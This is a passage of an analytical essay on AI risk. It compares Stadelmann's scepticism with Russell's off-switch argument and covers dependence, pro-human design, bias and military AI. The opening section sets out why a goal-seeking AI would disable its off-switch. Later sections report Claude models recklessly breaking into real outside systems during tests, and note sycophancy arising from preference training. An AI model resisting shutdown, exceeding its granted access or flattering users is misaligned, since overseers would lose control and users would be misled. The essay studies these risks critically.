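Such a system may also have a reason to avoid being switched off. If it has a 0.9 chance of reaching its goal when left running, but a 0.2 chance of being switched off first, its overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Disabling the switch raises that chance to 0.9. A system that ranks plans only by their chance of success will therefore prefer to disable the switch if it can, even though it has no fear of death.

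Russell proposes making the system uncertain about what people want. Suppose it estimates an 80% chance that its plan is worth 10 to them and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting without permission is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If people veto the plan whenever it is bad, the average rises to 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the system does better by leaving them in control. This works only if the system is still uncertain after training and people can recognise a bad plan.

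Stadelmann once came close to this position. In July 2023, Schlangenotto quoted him as saying that AI would be "absolutely safe" if developers always kept human beings as its reference point. Stadelmann considered alignment, the problem of bringing ever stronger systems into line with human values, much more important than machine consciousness. Russell would accept the conditional claim, but he thinks nobody yet knows how to meet the condition for systems more capable than people.

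Russell's concern also does not depend on confidence in today's models. In January 2026 he said that language models were reaching their limits and that general intelligence would probably need new ideas. He saw about a 25% chance that those breakthroughs would arrive before the investment bubble bursts, and he worried that companies would then have systems more powerful than people and no means of controlling them. A reader can therefore share much of Stadelmann's scepticism about language models and still reject his verdict on risk.

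Some of Stadelmann's own evidence supports Russell's premises. The risk article says that training chatbots on human preferences makes them sycophantic, which makes them terrible advisers for people with serious mental illness. The developers wanted helpful answers but used a score that rewarded pleasing ones and left out something that mattered. His speaker-recognition networks had also reached low error rates in an unintended way, which nobody could see from the scores. Neither case is close to extinction, but both show how training can produce something other than what the designers meant.

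The best answer available to Stadelmann is that people decide how much power an AI system has, however intelligent it is. In the TEDx talk he said that "agency ultimately stays with us". Somebody has to connect an AI system to a bank, a laboratory or a power station, and that person can limit what it may do there. If institutions keep those limits, a badly chosen objective leads to a contained accident. How reassuring this is depends on whether institutions will keep the limits, and Stadelmann himself fears that people will voluntarily hand their decisions to machines.

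### "Ridiculous" in 2023 and in 2026

To show that experts reject the fear, the risk article says that a "growing body of leading figures" has called it "ridiculous", citing a June 2023 magazine article. The guide uses the same word and cites a report from the same month about Meta's AI leaders, along with a 2024 newsletter by the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng. Meta was an AI developer with an interest in avoiding strict rules, so if commercial motives count against those who raise the alarm, as Stadelmann says, they count against Meta too.

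The field was already divided. A few weeks earlier, about 350 people had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Graphic News' *Experten der Künstlichen Intelligenz warnen vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories.

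Public interest then faded. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* described how people had started using AI for work, school and birthday parties and had stopped discussing the end of the world.

In 2026, though, people in the AI industry publicly called for a slower pace several times. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger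 model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

These calls show that "ridiculous" is a poor description of opinion among the people building the most advanced systems, but they don't show that a catastrophe is likely. Company leaders may want rules that smaller competitors can't afford. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026), and Stadelmann had made a similar accusation against the industry in 2025. The accusation is less convincing against the employees, many of whom would lose money if their companies slowed down.

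### Failures in the real world

The incidents of 2026 are better evidence than the opinions because they concern what AI systems did. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that the tests were a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, finding that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal anything.

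The cases show that an AI agent can break into outside systems by pursuing its assigned task too recklessly, and they weaken the idea that such behaviour exists only in science fiction. But the models were carrying out tasks that people had given them, not a plan of their own, which is far from trying to take power. People also made the mistake that let the models reach outside systems.

Someone who sees AI as a normal technology can therefore treat the incidents as ordinary engineering failures, to be fixed with better isolation and clear liability. Stadelmann's industrial work suggests a possible cause, since systems often fail when conditions in use differ from those in training. Russell's argument implies a more worrying reading, that the same reckless pursuit of a task becomes more dangerous as the agent becomes more capable, and four cases from one company are not enough evidence to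 show which reading is right.

### Acting before the evidence arrives

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as evidence. Someone who would accept only a working superintelligence has no evidence yet, and by the time one existed, a warning might be useless. But there is already some evidence if a known mechanism and small failures of the expected kind also count, though it is little help in estimating the probability of extinction.

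Monitoring is a sound policy only if a clear warning comes early enough to complete a response before the danger arrives. Responses can be slow. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. Stadelmann thinks that nobody can reasonably predict AI's development more than five years ahead, which leaves little room for delay even if forecasters predict those five years well.

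His strongest ground is the danger of acting on invented numbers. In the simplest case, a measure that removes a risk is worth taking if

p × L > C

where p is the probability of the disaster, L the loss and C the cost of the measure. With eight billion lives at stake, even a made-up probability of one in a million gives an expected loss of 8,000 lives. Anyone could justify almost any restriction in this way, and demanding evidence for p is a sensible protection.

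But C varies as much as p. Outside testing and incident reports cost relatively little and would be useful even if superintelligence never came, because agents already cause accidents. Officials can justify them with the evidence available in 2026, without accepting any forecast of extinction. A power to block training or a long pause would cost far more, and the case for either depends mainly on dangers nobody has yet observed. Stadelmann's demand for evidence is strongest against these measures, but his article doesn't specify what evidence should lead officials to stop ignoring the risk.

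## The risks he takes seriously and what he would do about them

Stadelmann's 2025 article for officials lists nine risks besides human extinction. Of these, he has since worked most on dependence on AI. He calls it "a major risk" but doesn't rank the list, while ZHAW's *Pro-human AI Design explained*, a page about his research, calls it "the major AI risk".

### Dependence

Stadelmann worries that people hand over decisions to AI because they assume it is more competent, and that they let it do work that would have taught them something. In an August 2025 interview with the magazine of the Swiss Evangelical Alliance, republished by Jesus.ch as *Die Chance für Christen ist so gross wie lange nicht mehr* ("Christians have not had such an opportunity for a long time"), he said that people hand over decisions because they see that AI handles text well and wrongly conclude that it handles everything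 else well too. He attributed the second problem to convenience. He uses AI himself to brainstorm, find titles for papers and shorten texts, but he rarely takes its suggestions unchanged. He also tried standard replies to emails and disliked them, because he cares about the wording of what he signs.

This danger doesn't require general intelligence, since a mediocre machine is enough if people overrate it. But better AI weakens Stadelmann's first worry and strengthens his second. Suppose a person makes the right decision 80% of the time and the machine 70%. Delegating then lowers accuracy by ten percentage points, and better information about the machine would correct the mistake. If the machine improves to 90%, delegating raises accuracy by ten points, but the person has little reason to keep practising. Stadelmann cites no study that measures how much skill people lose this way.

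### How much depends on his faith

Stadelmann's concern comes from his view of human nature. In an October 2024 lecture at the Faraday Institute, a Cambridge centre for science and religion, he based human worth on people being created "in the image of God". He said that relationship, responsibility and embracing limits characterise human life. On this view, someone who uses a machine to avoid struggling loses more than a skill. In the magazine interview he told Christians that people who know they are more than information processors need not feel intimidated by AI. He urged churches to help shape the technology, as they once founded schools and hospitals, instead of criticising those who build it.

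Elsewhere he argues in secular terms. *Assessing Deep Learning* (Segessenmann, Stadelmann and colleagues, 2023) sets out a research programme for the humanities. Stadelmann's three co-authors all worked at institutes for theology or religion, but the abstract starts from a secular observation, that engineers have mastered a technology whose workings remain partly mysterious. Rebekka von Wartburg-Kottler, a master's student in Stadelmann's group, quotes the paper's view of human nature in her project thesis, *Pro-human AI System Design*. According to the passages she selected, communities and shared practices make people who they are, and freedom in a plural society needs virtues that grow out of such relationships.

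Most of the argument doesn't depend on religious faith. Whether overusing AI makes people less skilled is an empirical question, and many non-believers value independence and friendship. Even someone who believes that the mind is an information processor can want to preserve their mental abilities.

The claim about limits is harder to put in secular terms. In the December 2025 primer *Pro-human AI design*, Stadelmann wrote that becoming limitless means becoming "less fully human". Yet spectacles and anaesthetics remove limits, and hardly anyone feels diminished by them. A Christian may answer that God gave people certain limits for their good. A secular reader needs another way to tell which limits are worth keeping, such as asking whether overcoming them by effort teaches anything. That test would justify keeping the struggle to write a difficult text, but not every limit Stadelmann wants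 people to embrace.

### Pro-human AI design

Stadelmann would address dependence through pro-human AI design, his term for building systems whose use strengthens what is good for people. He took the idea from research on social media. He recalls in the primer that companies added the "like" button to increase engagement, and that 15 years later it had changed how people write and argue. Researchers proposed "pro-social" alternatives, such as a button that shows readers where they agree with an opponent.

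Stadelmann's warning example for AI is a *New York Times* report on nearly 50 cases of psychosis among people who had been talking to ChatGPT. Nine people went to hospital and three died. He blames design choices that made the chatbot too agreeable in order to keep people using it. However, a count of cases can't show how many of these people would have fallen ill anyway.

In a May 2026 conference paper also called *Pro-human AI design*, Stadelmann, Heitz, von Wartburg-Kottler and colleagues turned the idea into a three-step method. The designer first lists the characteristics that make people human, which in the paper are connectedness, freedom, agency (the drive to shape one's world), embodiment with its limits, and transcendence (the search for purpose). The designer then examines how a particular system affects these characteristics in a particular job, and finally changes the system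 where it weakens them. The list is still unsettled, since von Wartburg-Kottler's thesis has six characteristics, including moral responsiveness.

The test case is the report a psychiatrist writes after seeing a patient. An existing AI system records the conversation, transcribes it and drafts the whole report, which the psychiatrist checks. Von Wartburg-Kottler argues that this saves time but takes away the useful work of recalling the patient, weighing impressions and deciding which questions to leave open. A psychiatrist who only corrects a draft reacts to the machine's version of the meeting. She sees little harm in doing this once, but expects that as a habit it could weaken attention to patients and independent judgement.

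In her redesigned system, the psychiatrist starts a section, for instance by typing keywords about the patient's mental state, and the system suggests how the text might continue. The psychiatrist accepts, changes or rejects each suggestion, as programmers do with coding assistants. The system never drafts the whole report, but it can still fill in routine sections such as current medication. She built the prototype on SwissGPT, a product supplied by AlpineAI.

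The results so far are preliminary and consist of an analysis and a prototype. Von Wartburg-Kottler says she did not measure any effects on psychiatrists. She also sees that they could come to accept suggestions without thinking, and that recording may make patients less open, which the new design does not change. She proposes a study comparing the two systems, and Stadelmann and colleagues outline a benchmark for rating how pro-human a system is. Both the study and the benchmark would have to follow people for months, because the alleged harm comes from routine.

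A designer also has to know in advance which chores matter. In the August 2025 interview, Stadelmann gave healthcare documentation as his example of work suited to AI, saying that a sober record of what was done is enough. Nine months later, he and his colleagues presented psychiatric reports as part of the care itself. The two positions are compatible if such reports differ from records like a nurse's notes on wound dressings, but a hospital manager buying one system for every ward could easily miss the difference.

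Cost is another obstacle. The primer says pro-human systems will benefit users, employers and vendors. Suppose a report takes 20 minutes by hand, 5 with full automation and 12 with suggestions. A clinic that chooses suggestions over full automation pays for 7 extra minutes per report and gets a benefit nobody has measured, while a competitor offers the 5-minute version. Unless better reports or fewer mistakes justify the extra time, pro-human design will need a customer who insists on it. This may be why Stadelmann wants governments to require it when they buy AI.

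### Market power and sovereignty

Stadelmann's worry about business models follows from the chatbot example, since a company that earns money from attention has a reason to build systems people can't stop using. In October 2024 he called manipulation for profit the immediate risk and the loss of human agency the medium-term one. In the risk article he also warns of monopoly. He argues that AI companies are spending enormous sums and openly aim to dominate their markets, so regulators and tax authorities should look more closely at how they make money.

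His remedy is technology sovereignty, which means real freedom to choose domestic or open-source alternatives at each stage of building and running AI. The economic case for it is that a supplier can't charge as much when customers can switch to an alternative cheaply. If switching costs a company 60,000 francs once, its current supplier can charge about 20,000 francs a year more than an equally good rival over a three-year contract before the company would save money by leaving.

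But "at each stage" is a demanding standard. A Swiss chatbot doesn't make its customers sovereign if it needs a foreign company's model and chips. Open-source models help with the need for a foreign model, but not with the need for foreign chips. No small country can produce everything itself, so in practice sovereignty would mean having several suppliers and being able to switch between them.

It is also what AlpineAI sells. In its website's title, as von Wartburg-Kottler cites it, the company promises "Swiss Made" AI applications for critical sectors, with a human touch. If governments favoured domestic suppliers, as Stadelmann recommends, the company he co-founded could gain customers. His biographical note in the manuscript of the risk article mentions that he helps to lead several organisations "in the digital space", but doesn't name AlpineAI. His interest is a reason to prefer measures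 that would also help AlpineAI's rivals, such as rules that let customers take their data to another supplier, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

### Fake content and local trust

Stadelmann advises people to assume that nobody can reliably recognise AI-generated content any more. He still considers misinformation a lesser public concern, except where it involves crime. He suggests that people dislike being fooled and will therefore move their trust back to smaller, more local and more personal relationships. He cites no evidence for this prediction.

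People do adapt to some deceptions, and many have learned to ignore emails from strangers promising a fortune. But they learn this way only if they find out that they were fooled. A fake video that confirms what someone already believes may never cause the unpleasant feeling that is supposed to change their behaviour. Stadelmann is also much more optimistic about deception than about dependence, where he expects people to choose convenience over good judgement.

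Closer relationships don't solve the problem either, because an honest friend may know nothing about a distant war. Suppose nine friends each have a 70% chance of being right about an event. Their majority is right about 90% of the time if they judge independently, but only 70% of the time if they all rely on the same video. In India in 2018, false rumours about child kidnappers spread through WhatsApp, often between people who knew each other, and mobs killed innocent strangers.

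His prediction could come true and still leave society worse off. In the primer he complains that social media have split society into bubbles that can hardly talk to each other. If people trusted only their own circles, that split might deepen. Friends can't replace someone who was there or has checked the records, so courts, election offices and careful newspapers would become more important as fakes improve.

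### Bias

Bias is the risk Stadelmann comes closest to calling solved. He argues that researchers know it comes from the training data, and that technical tools and existing laws against discrimination can deal with it. He thinks the issue no longer needs regulation or debate, only proper implementation, which he admits is difficult.

A lending example shows why debate is still necessary. A bank uses a model to predict which customers will fail to repay. In group A, 50 of 100 customers will fail to repay, and in group B, 20 of 100 will.

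| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will not repay | 50 | 20 |
| People the model flags | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged correctly | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged wrongly | 10 of 50 reliable customers | 4 of 80 reliable customers |

In both groups the model catches 80% of the people who won't repay, and 80% of its warnings are correct. But it wrongly flags 20% of reliable customers in group A and only 5% in group B. As long as the groups repay at different rates, an imperfect model can't make all three figures equal across the groups, even if the data contain no errors. Software can't decide which kind of equality matters most, so people have to make that choice.

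### Three recommendations

Stadelmann ends the risk article by recommending that governments teach people what AI is and isn't, regulate business models to create technology sovereignty, and fund research into AI that needs less data and energy, has more common sense and is pro-human by design.

He calls education the most important measure against dependence and anxiety. It should help with dependence that comes from overrating machines, but less with dependence that comes from convenience, since people who know how a lift works still take it. Schools can safely teach that a fluent answer may be false, but teaching Stadelmann's view that no plausible path leads to general intelligence would present one side of an open scientific argument as fact.

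The funding proposal would benefit his own field, since he researches alternatives to ever larger language models. Public money still makes sense there, because companies already pay for the dominant approach and have less reason to explore others. That would be true even if he were wrong about the limits of the dominant approach.

### When a mistake can't be undone

Dependence on AI is most dangerous in decisions where a wrong answer can kill. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, March 2026) applies Stadelmann's account of statistical learning to such decisions, especially in war. A model may be badly wrong on inputs far from its training examples and will often still assign high confidence to its answer. Developers can estimate this uncertainty, but the three researchers consider the methods resource-intensive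 and incomplete.

Even a high score can mislead. Take a model for visual inspection that is right on 95% of single images, and an object that needs 30 images. The chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 78.5%

Stadelmann and colleagues treat this as the chance of misjudging the object, which is correct only if the errors are independent and one error is enough to misjudge the object. The model would then have to be right on about 99.8% of images to judge 95% of objects correctly. If errors tend to occur together, or the software combines the images more cleverly, more objects are judged correctly.

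In one of their military examples, a system that ranks possible targets gives a site high priority because it resembles hostile sites from earlier conflicts. But civilians have started using the site for supplies since the data was collected, and only someone who knows this can see that the resemblance no longer means danger. In another example, analysts notice a slow shift in movements that a detector misses because it was trained to flag only sudden ones.

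The usual safeguard is a person who must approve the decision. Stadelmann and colleagues cite decades of automation research to show why this may not work. Under time pressure, or after long experience of a system that is usually right, people start approving its output without checking it. Supervision helps when the supervisor has time and can judge the case independently. This is a firm secular reason to worry about dependence, because people who delegate lose the skill they need to catch the machine's mistakes.

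They propose "co-learning", in which people and the AI system train together in realistic exercises. The soldiers learn when to distrust the system, and developers use recordings of the exercises to adapt it to the team. Much of this is still an aspiration, since the researchers know of no widely used generative AI system that keeps learning after release. For now, they advise organisations to decide who may switch a system off, require a person to give a short reason for every grave decision, and ask whether conditions have changed since training. They also want people to keep enough control to show mercy.

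One speculative passage contradicts Stadelmann's other work. The researchers imagine an assistant that belongs to a small group of soldiers and might "disintegrate" if they ignored it too often. Fear of losing this "digital comrade" would make them more likely to follow its ethical advice. That would use people's attachment to a machine to influence their decisions, the effect that made the chatbot in his primer so dangerous. The 2024 lecture had already included the "crazy idea" of using AI's power to manipulate for people's good. But a soldier who obeys to keep a digital companion is exercising less judgement, even if the advice is right.

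The case for caution should also compare AI with the alternatives. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes learned models as much more adaptable to changing conditions than traditional systems with fixed rules. Stadelmann and colleagues acknowledge that human experts make mistakes too. An organisation should therefore ask whether people cause less harm with the system than without it, under the conditions in which they will use it.

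### Certification and Swiss law

Certification is one way to require an answer before a system goes into service. ZHAW lists Stadelmann as a team member, not the leader, of certAInty, a completed project on a certification scheme for AI systems. The 2026 paper implies a limit to any such scheme. A test covers only the conditions the testers chose, so a certificate would have to state those conditions and lapse when they change.

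Stadelmann accepts some regulation. In the risk article he calls existing data-protection rules, such as those in the EU, adequate in principle and accuses the industry of ignoring some of them for profit. He wants the law to require explanations of AI decisions only where the context calls for them. His approach therefore depends largely on enforcement, which is difficult against the large companies he worries about.

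Switzerland has also relied on its existing laws. The Federal Office of Communications' *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (12 February 2025) noted that the country had no overarching law on AI. In a legal analysis for the government, the justice ministry (EJPD) concluded that Swiss law applies fully to AI, but that parliament would have to change some laws if Switzerland ratified the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The government decided in February 2025 to seek ratification, with a draft due by the end of 2026. The convention could strengthen protection against discrimination, but it deals with people's rights, so Stadelmann's main demand, the regulation of AI business models, would need a different law.
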